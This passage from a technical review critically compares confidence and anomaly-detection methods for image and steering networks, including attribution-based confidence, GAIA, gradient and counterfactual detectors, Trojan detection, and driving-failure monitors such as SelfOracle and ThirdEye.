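The reviewer also found it hard to compare methods from curves. The submitted version included results for softmax values and for a Bayesian network, whose weights are uncertain quantities. The reviewer couldn't tell whether ABC was better than the Bayesian network, or whether the researchers had calibrated the softmax values first. An SRI abstract, *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Network*, also mentions a comparison with the logits. The published text describes none of these comparisons.

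MNIST and ImageNet are general research image collections. Neither paper reports tests on pictures from vehicles or military sensors, although the US Army Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the ABC work. The researchers name the processor and graphics card they used but give no running times.

### The dispute over held-out data

ABC's main practical advantage is that it needs no held-out data. The same reviewer doubted that this mattered much, since developers almost always keep such data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Jha and colleagues answer that privacy, security or other practical constraints may prevent the data from being supplied with the network.

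The developer usually has held-out data, while a buyer may receive only the network. But the developer could fit Platt scaling before delivery and include its two constants without sharing any images. The buyer would then have a corrected softmax score that takes almost no extra computation, but could not refit the constants without data when conditions change. ABC avoids that problem because it has no fitted constants.

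The acceptance note for the paper by Jha and colleagues included a request for a simple demonstration comparing ABC with Platt scaling. In response, they included one plot in the published version, showing how the two scores are distributed for digits rotated by 50 degrees. The reviewer who had asked about held-out data noted that Platt scaling also lowers confidence on unfamiliar pictures, and was still not convinced that ABC did better. The reviewer kept a rating just above the acceptance threshold and thought that ABC needed more work before people would use it.

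The plot cannot settle the question because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so to test detection, the researchers would have needed to compare ABC's AUROC with that of the score before Platt scaling. The reviewer suggested combining the two methods to see whether ABC adds information, but the published paper doesn't try this.

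The other reviewers were more positive. One called the paper a valuable contribution after reading the reply, but had wanted a test on a simple classifier whose calibration the researchers could control, to show whether an ABC value of 0.8 corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of being right. This reviewer also thought the paper focused too much on adversarial examples and not enough on ordinary uncertainty.

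### Attackers who know about the check

The attacks in these experiments were designed only to cause wrong answers. An attacker who knows about the confidence check also tries to pass it. To pass a check such as ABC, the attacker must find an image that has a wrong label and an ordinary-looking attribution pattern, so that masking a few important pixels doesn't change the label.

A reviewer warned Jha and colleagues that an attacker who took the attribution map into account could get high ABC scores for adversarial examples. The researchers acknowledge this risk in both papers. They cite a 2017 study by Ghorbani and colleagues, which found that two images can look the same to a person and get the same label but have different attributions. Jha and colleagues conclude that an attacker can defeat either the network or the attribution check separately, but argue that defeating both at once should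 be harder.

It is plausibly harder to change an image's label while keeping its attributions ordinary, because one image has to meet both conditions. The study by Ghorbani and colleagues doesn't show how much harder, since it kept the label and changed the attributions, the reverse of what an informed attacker needs. Neither 2019 paper tests an attack with both aims. The masking paper reports that current attacks fail to pass both checks, but those attacks were not designed to pass the second one.

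*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that most other detection methods fail against new attacks or attackers who know about the defence. Methods that learn from examples of known attacks are especially likely to miss new ones. ABC avoids this weakness because it doesn't learn from attacks, but it can still fail against someone who knows how it works.

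Raghuram and colleagues, who include one of ABC's inventors, proposed a detector that compares activity inside the network with that for normal pictures. They also designed an attack against this type of detector and included it in their evaluation. Such an adaptive evaluation tests security more fairly than standard attacks do, though it covers only the attackers that the researchers thought of. ABC needs a similar test before anyone relies on it against a capable opponent.

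Informed attackers had less success against Kalita and Singh's consistency check, but some attacks still got past it. If ABC behaves similarly, it would make attacks harder but not impossible. That may be enough against a prankster using a sticker, but a military opponent could make many more attempts.

Combining ABC with adversarial training, which makes a network harder to mislead by training it on attacked pictures, might also cause problems. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training also concentrates attribution on fewer features, and they see the two defences as complementary. However, if the answer for an ordinary picture depends on fewer features, masking those features could change the label more often, causing more alarms on unattacked pictures. The masking paper doesn't test the combination.

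### Later tests

In *Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric*, Fernandes, Raj and colleagues (2020) used ABC to detect videos in which software had replaced a person's face. Three of them had helped invent ABC. They trained a network to recognise people, using the first 80% of the genuine face images in each of three video collections. They then computed ABC for the remaining 20% and for faces from the fake videos. The genuine faces scored above 0.94, and the fakes scored lower.

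The researchers report an average "validation accuracy" of more than 96%, but it isn't clear whether this is the share of faces they correctly sorted into real and fake or the share of people the network correctly identified. The genuine test images also appear to be later frames from the training videos, so they were probably very similar to the training images, which would make high scores for them unsurprising. A new genuine video of the same person, with different light or a different camera, would have been a harder test. The paper doesn't compare the metric with any other method, so a plain softmax score might have done equally well.

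The threshold is another problem for the claim that ABC needs no held-out data. Fernandes and colleagues used 0.94, but even a threshold of 0.85 would have rejected 30% of the ordinary digits in the 2019 test, so the right threshold evidently depends on the network and the pictures. An engineer needs familiar pictures to find it, though not their correct labels. A buyer who has only the network can compute ABC but cannot soundly decide which values are too low.

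No one appears to have independently replicated the 2019 results or published a comparison of ABC with the main alternatives on the same networks and images, so ABC may perform better or worse than the original curves suggest. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) found that several other recent methods for judging a network's reliability in use were hard to reproduce even with their original data and networks, and harder still to run on anything else. When the methods did run on the same material, they were difficult to compare because there were no clear performance measures.

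## Unusual attribution patterns as a warning sign

ABC uses attributions only to choose which pixels to alter, and then has to run the network on every altered copy. A second family of methods checks whether the attributions themselves look abnormal, which requires no altered copies. These methods assume that if a network is trained on vans and road signs, its attributions for the answer "van" should be strong and concentrated when the picture shows a van, but weak and scattered when it shows a cow. Researchers built most of these methods to detect unfamiliar or attacked inputs, and it is less clear how well they detect ordinary errors.

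### How GAIA works

The best-known example is GAIA, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, designed for image networks. It computes gradients for the feature maps inside the network and not for the pixels. Feature maps are grids like those that Grad-CAM uses. The gradient for cell A(i,j) is the slope of the predicted label's logit z(c):

g(i,j) = ∂z(c)/∂A(i,j)

GAIA comes in two versions. GAIA-Z counts the slopes that are not exactly zero. A slope is zero when a small change in the cell has no effect on the logit. This is common in networks with ReLU units, which output 0 for every negative input. Chen and colleagues observed that unfamiliar pictures produced far fewer zero slopes than familiar ones, especially in the deeper layers. The value for each feature map k is

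Z(k) = cells with a non-zero slope / all cells in the map

If the slopes in a map of four cells are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0, the value is 0.25. If they are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1. GAIA-Z then combines the values of all K maps, across all the layers used, into one score:

score = √[Z(1)² + Z(2)² + … + Z(K)²]

A high score is a warning. Two maps with values of 0.25 and 0.5 score 0.56, and two maps with values of 1 each score 1.41. Squaring the values gives large ones more weight, and in the researchers' tests this worked better than simply adding the values up.

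The theoretical argument is that a feature whose slope is always zero must get zero attribution. A dense pattern of slopes therefore means that the network spreads importance over many features. This explains what the count measures, but it doesn't prove that unfamiliar pictures must have dense patterns, a link that has only been observed so far.

GAIA-A uses the average slope over each feature map, which is also the weight that Grad-CAM gives the map. Unfamiliar pictures tended to produce more extreme averages. The calculation has four steps:

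1. Add up the logarithms of all the softmax values, and compute the slopes of this sum with respect to the last feature map.
2. Compute the slopes of the last feature map with respect to the maps in earlier layers.
3. For each earlier map, divide the size of the average slope from step 2 by the square root of the size of the average slope from step 1.
4. Combine the results for all maps with the same square-root formula as in GAIA-Z.

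The division helps because the two averages move in opposite directions on unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.84 with the slopes from step 1 alone, 0.85 with those from step 2 alone, and 0.92 with both.

To use either version, an engineer needs access to the inside of the network and some familiar pictures to set the alarm threshold, but not training data or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

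### GAIA's results

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on pictures from other collections, such as house numbers, scenes and textures. They used a ResNet34 for each CIFAR dataset and a larger network, BiT-S, for ImageNet. The table shows the average AUROC for separating these pictures from familiar ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
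| Energy | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GAIA-A | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 3% for GAIA-Z and 51% for the softmax score. On ImageNet, it was 37% for GAIA-A and 77% for the softmax score. ASH, which prunes the network's internal activity, did better still on ImageNet, at 32%, but Chen and colleagues note that it needs careful tuning.

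GAIA-Z did much worse on some datasets than its average scores suggest. On a second network trained on CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of 0.97 for house numbers but 0.73 for Tiny ImageNet, whose everyday objects look much more like the training pictures. The softmax score reached 0.78 on Tiny ImageNet. In the ImageNet tests, GAIA-Z reached 0.98 on textures but 0.84 on iNaturalist's plants and animals, compared with 0.88 for the softmax score.

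Someone using GAIA still has to choose which layers to use, although Chen and colleagues describe the method as free of settings. For ImageNet, they used only the last of the network's four blocks. Using all four would have raised GAIA-A's FPR95 from 37% to 42%. On CIFAR-10, however, GAIA-Z worked best with all four blocks.

They also report that GAIA does worse on vision transformers, and say this is because the way these networks encode position makes attribution harder. GAIA-Z probably has a more basic problem with vision transformers. These networks typically use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so gradients are rarely exactly zero, and GAIA-Z's count of nonzero gradients would be close to its maximum for every picture. *When to Trust a PFN*, which tests confidence scores on networks for tabular data, replaces the count with the average size of the gradient. This avoids the problem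 but makes the result a different score from GAIA-Z.

### An independent test

GAIA did much worse in a test by a different team. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detectors, including GAIA-A, on medical and industrial images. In the main experiment, a network trained on clean photographs of skin lesions was given photographs that also contained a colour chart or ink marks. None of the 13 methods in GAIA-A's group, which rely mainly on the network's output or last layers, reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the charts, while the best methods that use features from earlier layers reached 0.97. Judging by the order in which the paper lists its methods, GAIA-A's AUROC was 0.51 for charts in lesion-like colours and 0.48 for the others, no better than guessing.

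This test differs from the original one because GAIA was designed for inputs from new categories. A lesion beside a colour chart still belongs to a known category, and the network may classify it correctly for clear reasons. An engineer would still want a warning, because some of the marks caused errors. Purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The paper's main finding is that most detectors worked better on objects that resembled what the network had learned to recognise. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. For ink in colours unlike a lesion's, no method had an AUROC above 0.75. Scores computed from a network's own features or gradients may therefore fail on some of the same inputs as the network.

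### Gradients for artificial labels

Other detectors use the gradients of the network's weights, which training normally uses to adjust the weights. Computing these gradients requires a target label, but the correct label isn't known when the network is in operation, so the detectors use an artificial one.

GradNorm's target gives every label the same probability, as *DAVIS* (2026) explains. The method measures the mismatch between this target and the softmax values, computes the slope of the mismatch for each weight, and adds up the sizes of the slopes. For the weight W(k,m) that connects feature f(m) to label k in the last layer, with n labels, the slope is

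f(m) × (p(k) − 1/n)

With three labels, softmax values of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 differ from 1/3 by a total of 1.29, while values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 differ by only 0.13. GradNorm multiplies this total by the overall size of the features, so it is partly a softmax score in another form. A high GradNorm score therefore indicates a familiar input. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.86 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on CIFAR-100, well below that of the plain softmax score.

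In Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib's *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), large slopes have the opposite meaning and suggest that an input is unfamiliar. The slopes are computed for a target in which every label is present at once, which was never true of a training picture. The researchers hypothesize that the network would need bigger adjustments to fit this target for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one. They add up the squared slopes in each layer to get a short list of numbers for each picture. A small second network then learns to tell the lists of normal pictures from those of abnormal ones.

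On CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with PGD, the gradient method had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.50 for the softmax score and 0.76 for the best version of the Mahalanobis distance. On the simpler FGSM attack, the Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect and the gradient method reached 0.93. Lee and colleagues found that collections of unfamiliar pictures were harder to detect the more they resembled the training data. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was above 0.99 for house numbers and 0.97 for Tiny ImageNet.

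The second network needs labelled examples of abnormal pictures, and Lee and colleagues took its training and test examples from the same set. The softmax score uses no such examples, so the comparison favours the gradient method. The comparison also doesn't show how the detector would handle an attack missing from its training data, which is the case that matters most against a military opponent.

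A more recent method uses the direction of gradients instead of a second network. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, observed that the directions that strengthen the predicted label are consistent around a familiar picture but conflict around an unfamiliar one. Their method changes the features based on these directions and estimates the new logits without running the network again. *GradPCA* (2025) calls detectors such as GAIA "abnormality-based" because they look for a strange response without first modelling normal data. They therefore need no training data, but they depend on an assumption about what a strange response looks like.

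### The size of a verified explanation

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested their score on ordinary errors as well as unfamiliar pictures. A verified explanation is a set of pixels chosen so that, as long as they keep their values, no small change to the others can alter the label. Their program, VeriX+, starts with the pixels that seem to matter least and uses a solver to prove which of them can safely vary. The pixels that must stay fixed form the explanation, and their number is the score.

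A large VeriX+ explanation is a warning sign that the network's answer may be wrong. On a small network for handwritten digits, explanations had an average of 177 of the 784 pixels when the answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. If a picture is close to the border between two labels, slight changes to its pixels are enough to change the label, so VeriX+ has to keep more pixels fixed. ABC treats dependence on a few pixels as a bad sign, but this doesn't contradict the VeriX+ result, because ABC resets pixels completely while VeriX+ changes many pixels slightly.

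Wu and colleagues collected 500 right and 500 wrong answers for handwritten digits, and as many of each for German traffic signs. They describe explanation size as competitive with the maximum softmax probability for detecting errors. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on 700 of the 1,000 answers, using both scores, and tested it on the other 300. It correctly labeled 82% of the digit answers and 73% of the traffic sign answers as right or wrong, where guessing would give 50%.

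Real networks are wrong much less than half the time. If a network got 6% of its answers wrong, and the classifier correctly judged 82% of right answers and 82% of wrong answers, only about 23% of the answers it flagged as wrong would be errors.

Within the same paper, explanation size worked better for detecting unfamiliar pictures than for detecting errors, and its advantage over the softmax score was clearer. When the digit network received grey versions of CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs, explanation size had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98, beating the softmax score on both.

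The score itself needs no training data, but it is far too slow to compute in a moving vehicle. Computing one explanation took an average of 28 seconds for a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of ten units each, and more than four minutes for a small convolutional network that reads traffic signs. The score could still help engineers examine individual failures after a test drive.

### Clusters of saliency maps

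A neural network can give the right answer based on the wrong part of an image. In *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions*, Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes (2023) call any prediction made this way aberrant, even if it is correct. They worked with a commercial program that checks X-rays of animals for broken limbs. If the program reports a fracture because of a metal object elsewhere in the image, a vet will probably stop trusting it.

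Their method uses Grad-CAM to find the area of the X-ray that influenced the answer, then crops the image to that area. A second network turns the crop and its saliency map into a list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbour method assigns the list to one of six clusters. The method needs labelled data, and the researchers had 3,970 X-rays on which veterinary experts had drawn boxes around the fractures. They trained the second network on a small labelled set.

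Radiologists then reviewed crops that missed the marked fractures. They judged 81% of these crops aberrant in one cluster, 25% in another and less than 5% in each of the others. Most of the aberrant crops were zoomed-out views, which suggests that the program had not focused on any particular bone. The original program's precision was 76.8%. Precision in the five clusters other than the worst one was between 91.5% and 100%, while recall fell by 7.2%, not counting aberrant predictions.

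Tersol Montserrat and colleagues compared the result with the original program, but not with a version of that program that withheld the answers with the lowest softmax scores. That simpler step might also have raised precision. The method also assumes that Grad-CAM shows what the answer depended on, and the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

### Counterfactual methods

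A counterfactual method asks what would have to change for the network to answer differently, or what the answer would be if part of the network were missing. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the first question. They start from the picture's features f and search for the nearest point c(k) that would get each other label k, with the help of stored training examples. The score is

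average over k of ‖c(k) − f‖ / ‖f − μ‖

where μ is the average of the training features. A low score means that the picture is close to the borders with other labels, which the researchers expect of unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, the better of their two search methods had an FPR95 of 14%, against 57% for the softmax score and 53% for the nearest-neighbour distance. On CIFAR-10 the best result was 26%, against 32% and 24%.

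Stoica and colleagues tested only pictures from other collections. A picture of a blurred van can also be close to the border between "van" and "road sign", so one couldn't tell from a low score whether a picture was unfamiliar or just hard. The score might detect ordinary errors for the same reason, but they did not test this.

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) uses the second question to detect adversarial examples. It removes one filter at a time from the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces one feature map, and records how far the predicted label's probability falls, which gives a list with one number per filter. It then compares this list with the list for a prototype, the picture of the same label on which the network is most confident. The method therefore needs normal pictures from which to choose a prototype for each label, but no attacked ones.

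On 6,000 ImageNet pictures, Debbi raised an alarm if the predicted label was not among the five whose prototypes matched best. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how often the alarm went off. BIM is an iterative attack closely related to PGD, and Square makes random changes.

| Pictures | Attack succeeded | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 30% |
| FGSM, chosen label | 91% | 91% |
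| PGD, chosen label | 93% | 86% |
| BIM, chosen label | 93% | 100% |
| CW, chosen label | 33% | 66% |
| Square, any wrong label | 58% | 66% |

A false alarm rate of 30% on ordinary pictures is too high for a vehicle. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the rate was 10%, but most attacks there failed. One version of FGSM produced the intended answer on only 10% of the pictures, while CausAdv flagged 85% of them. CausAdv therefore seems to detect alterations to a picture even when they do not produce the intended answer.

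The perfect result on BIM may have occurred because the attack pushed the probability almost to 1, since removing any single filter left the probability unchanged on those pictures. If so, an attacker could avoid detection by stopping earlier. A second rule in the paper requires the picture and its prototype to share their most important filters. Only 1,400 to 1,675 of the 6,000 ordinary pictures passed, so this rule would raise a false alarm on more than 70% of them.

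### Networks with planted triggers

Attributions can also help a buyer decide whether to accept a network. A supplier or an intruder can plant a Trojan in a network by training it to behave normally except when a picture contains a secret trigger, such as a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Confidence scores may not help, because the network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when the trigger appears.

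Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, developed a test at SRI, where the ABC work also took place. It needs a few ordinary pictures with known labels but no examples of the trigger:

1. For each label, compute how much each unit in the second-to-last layer contributes to that label on pictures of other things.
2. Rank the units by this attribution. Units that respond to a trigger tend to be near the top for the label that the attacker wants.
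3. Switch these units on artificially, a few at a time, and measure the network's accuracy. It falls sharply if a few units control the trigger, and more gradually in a clean network.
4. Give the accuracy curves for all labels to a detector that has learned from other networks, some clean and some with Trojans.

The last step requires a detector trained on many networks. Sikka and colleagues used between 810 and 1,104 networks in each of four test collections, and trained the detector on 80% of them. With integrated gradients, the AUROC was 0.95 for digit networks and 0.89 for the simplest traffic-sign collection, but it fell to 0.75 and 0.72 on two more varied ones. The detector scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on every kind of sign, but only 0.55, hardly better than guessing, when it worked on just one kind, which is the type of trigger a careful attacker would probably choose.

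A good result gives no information about any particular output, so this is an acceptance test and not a confidence score. It could add to the evidence a buyer collects before installing a network, but it can't replace checks during operation.

### From unfamiliar pictures to wrong answers

GAIA's results are impressive for unfamiliar pictures, but evidence from other scores suggests that it may not detect errors on familiar ones. GRAM, for example, detected unfamiliar pictures well in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues but was useless for finding errors.

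GAIA may also miss some errors. If spray hides half of a van and the visible part looks just like a road sign, the network may respond as it does to real road signs, with a few clear grounds for its answer and many zero slopes. The label would then be wrong, but GAIA-Z would still be low. GAIA-Z would be more likely to help with a picture so blurred that it gives weak evidence for many labels, but the softmax score is usually low for such pictures too.

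Even among unfamiliar pictures, the ones that are easy to detect aren't always the ones that cause mistakes. When Anthony and colleagues compared ink colours, the correlation between the network's loss of accuracy and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.39. This is weak evidence because they compared so few colours, but this comparison is the one that matters for preventing errors.

The choice of test pictures can also exaggerate a method's value. A detector may respond to the resolution or framing typical of a collection rather than to its new content. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated gain in detection to the identity of the datasets. In its results for an ImageNet network, the energy score had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on iNaturalist, at 0.97 against 0.94. Both had an AUROC of 0.77 on SSB-hard, a collection of new categories that closely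 resemble the known ones. Hard familiar pictures are closer to the SSB-hard case than to the iNaturalist case.

An engineer could test GAIA directly with little effort by computing both versions for a set of familiar pictures with known labels, measuring the AUROC for right against wrong answers, and checking whether adding GAIA to the softmax score improves it. Without such a result, a GAIA alarm is a reason to suspect an unfamiliar input, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the label is right.

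## Predicting driving failures from attribution maps

Driving experiments meet an engineer's needs better than tests on unfamiliar pictures because they count failures. In a typical experiment, a network receives pictures from a front camera and outputs a steering angle several times a second. A runtime monitor has to raise an alarm a few seconds before the car leaves the road. At 30 mph, the speed used in several of these tests, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

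A steering network outputs one number instead of a value for each label, so it has no softmax values to use as a simple confidence score. A single wrong angle also rarely matters, because a car that steers two degrees too far left can correct itself in the next frame. A run of such errors, however, will take it off the road. Most of the experiments therefore define failure by what the car does rather than by the error in a single output.

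### A failure predictor trained on saliency maps

An early study did use the error in each frame. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained one network to predict the mistakes of another. The network under observation was PilotNet, a small steering network, and they had 54,000 frames from one front camera. The method has four steps:

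1. Train a deliberately weak version of PilotNet, so that there are enough mistakes to learn from.
2. Compute a saliency map for each frame with VisualBackProp, which combines the feature maps of successive layers to show where in the picture the network responds most strongly.
3. Record the difference between the network's steering angle and the correct one.
4. Train a second network, of the same design, to predict this difference from the saliency map.

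A frame counted as unsafe if the steering error was above five degrees. For comparison, a failure predictor was also trained on the camera images themselves. The table shows the share of unsafe frames that each version caught.

| Steering angle | Saliency maps | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The saliency maps helped most on gentle curves, though even there the predictor missed more than half of the unsafe frames. The maps made no difference on the sharpest turns. PilotNet did worst at junctions and sharp turns, perhaps because it had no navigation data to indicate which way the driver meant to go. A predictor can catch many of these errors by recognising a junction from the camera image alone.

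The table is hard to interpret because Mohseni and colleagues give no false alarm rate, and a predictor that raises more alarms will catch more failures, whatever its input. But they report that the version with saliency maps also estimated the size of the error more accurately, so extra alarms probably don't explain the whole difference.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool had already shown in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) that a network can learn to predict such errors on real driving data. They compared a steering model's output with what human drivers did, and proposed using the predictions to warn the driver early. Both methods need examples of the network's mistakes, which a carmaker can collect for ordinary roads but not for conditions nobody has anticipated.

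### SelfOracle, which looks only at the picture

SelfOracle avoids that problem by learning only from normal driving. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads rebuilds them well but does badly on snowy ones. Its score is the mean squared difference between the picture and the rebuilt version, averaged over recent frames.

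To set the alarm threshold, the researchers fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. They then chose the value that only a small share of normal scores should exceed.

The tests of SelfOracle used a driving simulator made by the online school Udacity, with three steering networks on three tracks. In most of the 72 simulations, darkness, rain, snow or fog gradually came and went. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for the best-performing autoencoder at two settings.

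| Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal laps | False alarms, changed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 12% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5% | 32% |

The threshold worked as intended on normal laps. In changed conditions, most alarms were false at both settings. DeepRoad, an older method that compares each picture with a sample of training pictures, predicted only 33% of the failures at the 5% setting.

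SelfOracle's performance hardly dropped when it had to warn of a failure six seconds ahead. The researchers advise caution about this result because the weather in the simulator worsened smoothly and signs of trouble were visible long before each failure, so SelfOracle was to some extent detecting bad weather.

SelfOracle also uses no information from the steering network, so its score for a given picture is the same whether that network is well or badly trained.

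### How ThirdEye works

ThirdEye replaces the picture with an attribution map, which depends on the steering network as well. Two of SelfOracle's inventors were on the team, and Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *ThirdEye*. It has five steps:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for each frame. The map holds the slope of the steering angle for every pixel, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the frame.
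2. Summarize the map as one number.
3. Take the highest number in each window of about one second, so that a brief spike counts.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution to the results from normal driving and set the threshold at its 95th percentile.
5. During use, raise an alarm when a window's result is above the threshold.

There are three versions of step 2. If h(1) to h(N) are the values in the current map and g(1) to g(N) are those in the map for the previous frame, the first two are:

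average = [h(1) + … + h(N)] / N

change over time = [(h(1) − g(1)) + … + (h(N) − g(N))] / N

The remaining version is a reconstruction error. It uses an autoencoder like SelfOracle's, but trained on attribution maps instead of pictures.

The researchers give an example of why this might work. On a sunny lap, most of the attribution lay along the two edges of the lane. A few seconds before a failure in bad conditions, much of the attribution had moved to the background.

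Their explanation of the average doesn't fit the rest of the method. They expect it to fall before a failure, because attribution becomes weaker and more scattered, but the alarm goes off when the score is too high. This version still caught 89% of failures, so the average must usually have risen.

The formula for change over time also has a flaw as printed. Increases and decreases in attribution cancel out, so the formula measures only the change in the map's average. If all the attribution moved from a lane marking to a tree without changing in strength, the score would be zero, even though ThirdEye should detect this kind of shift. The software may use absolute values, since a Gamma distribution covers only positive scores, but there is no mention of this in the paper.

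### ThirdEye's results

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the same simulator with DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia. They ran 21 laps in severe weather or darkness, 30 in milder rain, fog or snow, and 20 in sunshine with faulty versions of the network. The faults imitated developers' mistakes, such as mislabelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The car left the road 349 times, and 66% of these failures occurred with the faulty networks.

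The researchers counted an alarm if it came in a one-second window set one, two or three seconds before the failure. With the window three seconds before, the version based on change over time still caught 98% of failures, averaged over the three groups. The table compares this version's results with SelfOracle's, averaged over the three warning times.

| Cause of failure | ThirdEye precision | ThirdEye recall | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle recall |
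|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 30% | 100% | 23% | 87% |
| Milder weather | 34% | 96% | 23% | 98% |
| Faulty network | 69% | 100% | 48% | 74% |

ThirdEye's average F3 score was 0.85, compared with 0.57 for SelfOracle. However, its average precision was only 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false. The threshold also allows alarms in 5% of windows during normal driving, which means a false alarm about every 20 seconds on a sunny road if windows last one second.

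The paper may understate SelfOracle's F3 score. It reports 0.33 for severe weather, but its formula gives 0.68 for a precision of 23% and a recall of 87%. An average of F3 scores can differ from the F3 score calculated from average precision and recall, but a gap this large suggests either a mistake or very uneven results. Replacing 0.33 with 0.68 would raise SelfOracle's overall score to about 0.69 and reduce ThirdEye's lead from 0.28 to 0.16.

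### The 2024 comparison

Neither paper compared its method with a deep ensemble or with Monte Carlo dropout, which measure how much several predictions disagree. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) made that comparison in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. Tonella and Stocco had helped develop both SelfOracle and ThirdEye, so they had no obvious reason to favour the other two methods. The study reused the three groups of simulations, this time counting 265 failures, and used the variance of the predicted steering angles as the score. The table shows F3 scores for each group and the averages over all groups.

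| Monitor | Severe weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average F3 | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 78% | 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 60% | 79% |
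| ThirdEye | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 24% | 88% |

ThirdEye caught more failures than SelfOracle, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. Five networks were enough to beat ThirdEye in every group.

ThirdEye was also by far the slowest, taking 105 times as long as the ensembles. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per picture, an ensemble of 50 took 17.7 and SelfOracle took 12.8. If the comparison is with the ensemble of five, ThirdEye could process only about four pictures a second. The 2022 paper had argued that attribution maps were efficient, while methods such as uncertainty measures might be too slow for real-time use.

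The speed comparison depends on the hardware and the network. Grewal and colleagues ran everything on an ordinary processor, but a graphics card could compute the 20 gradients for each SmoothGrad map in parallel. DAVE-2 is also small, at about 4.7 megabytes, and running five copies of a modern driving network would take much more computation.

The ensembles' scores may overstate how well they predict failures, for two reasons. First, the researchers tried many ensemble sizes and dropout settings, then reported the best three of each type at their best thresholds, all on the same failures. Second, they had to train new networks for the ensembles, while the simulations came from earlier work, so the ensembles appear to have judged images from drives in which another network was steering. If so, several healthy networks were checking the faulty ones, whereas a real car's ensemble would share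 its training data, including any faults in it, with the network that steers.

### Why the ranking changed

ThirdEye outscored SelfOracle 0.85 to 0.57 in 2022 but trailed it 0.66 to 0.75 in 2024. Both comparisons used simulations from the same collection, so the results must differ mainly because the researchers scored the simulations differently.

Grewal and colleagues point to the time windows, which were always 15 frames long in the earlier tests. The three groups of simulations came from different computers with different frame rates, so 15 frames could cover more time in one group than in another. The 2024 test used each simulation's actual frame rate, so that one second meant the same in every simulation.

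The thresholds also changed. In 2022 both methods used the 95th percentile of normal scores. In 2024 each method used the threshold that suited it best, the 99th percentile for SelfOracle and the 95th for ThirdEye. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, and SelfOracle's precision in severe weather rose from 23% to 72%. Its recall also rose, from 87% to 95%, which a higher threshold can't cause, so the new windows must also have had a large effect.

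ThirdEye kept the same summary and threshold, but its precision in milder weather fell from 34% to 12%, most likely because of the new windows. A result that changes this much with window length is a weak basis for choosing a monitor. The doubtful F3 score in the 2022 paper also makes the reversal look bigger than it was.

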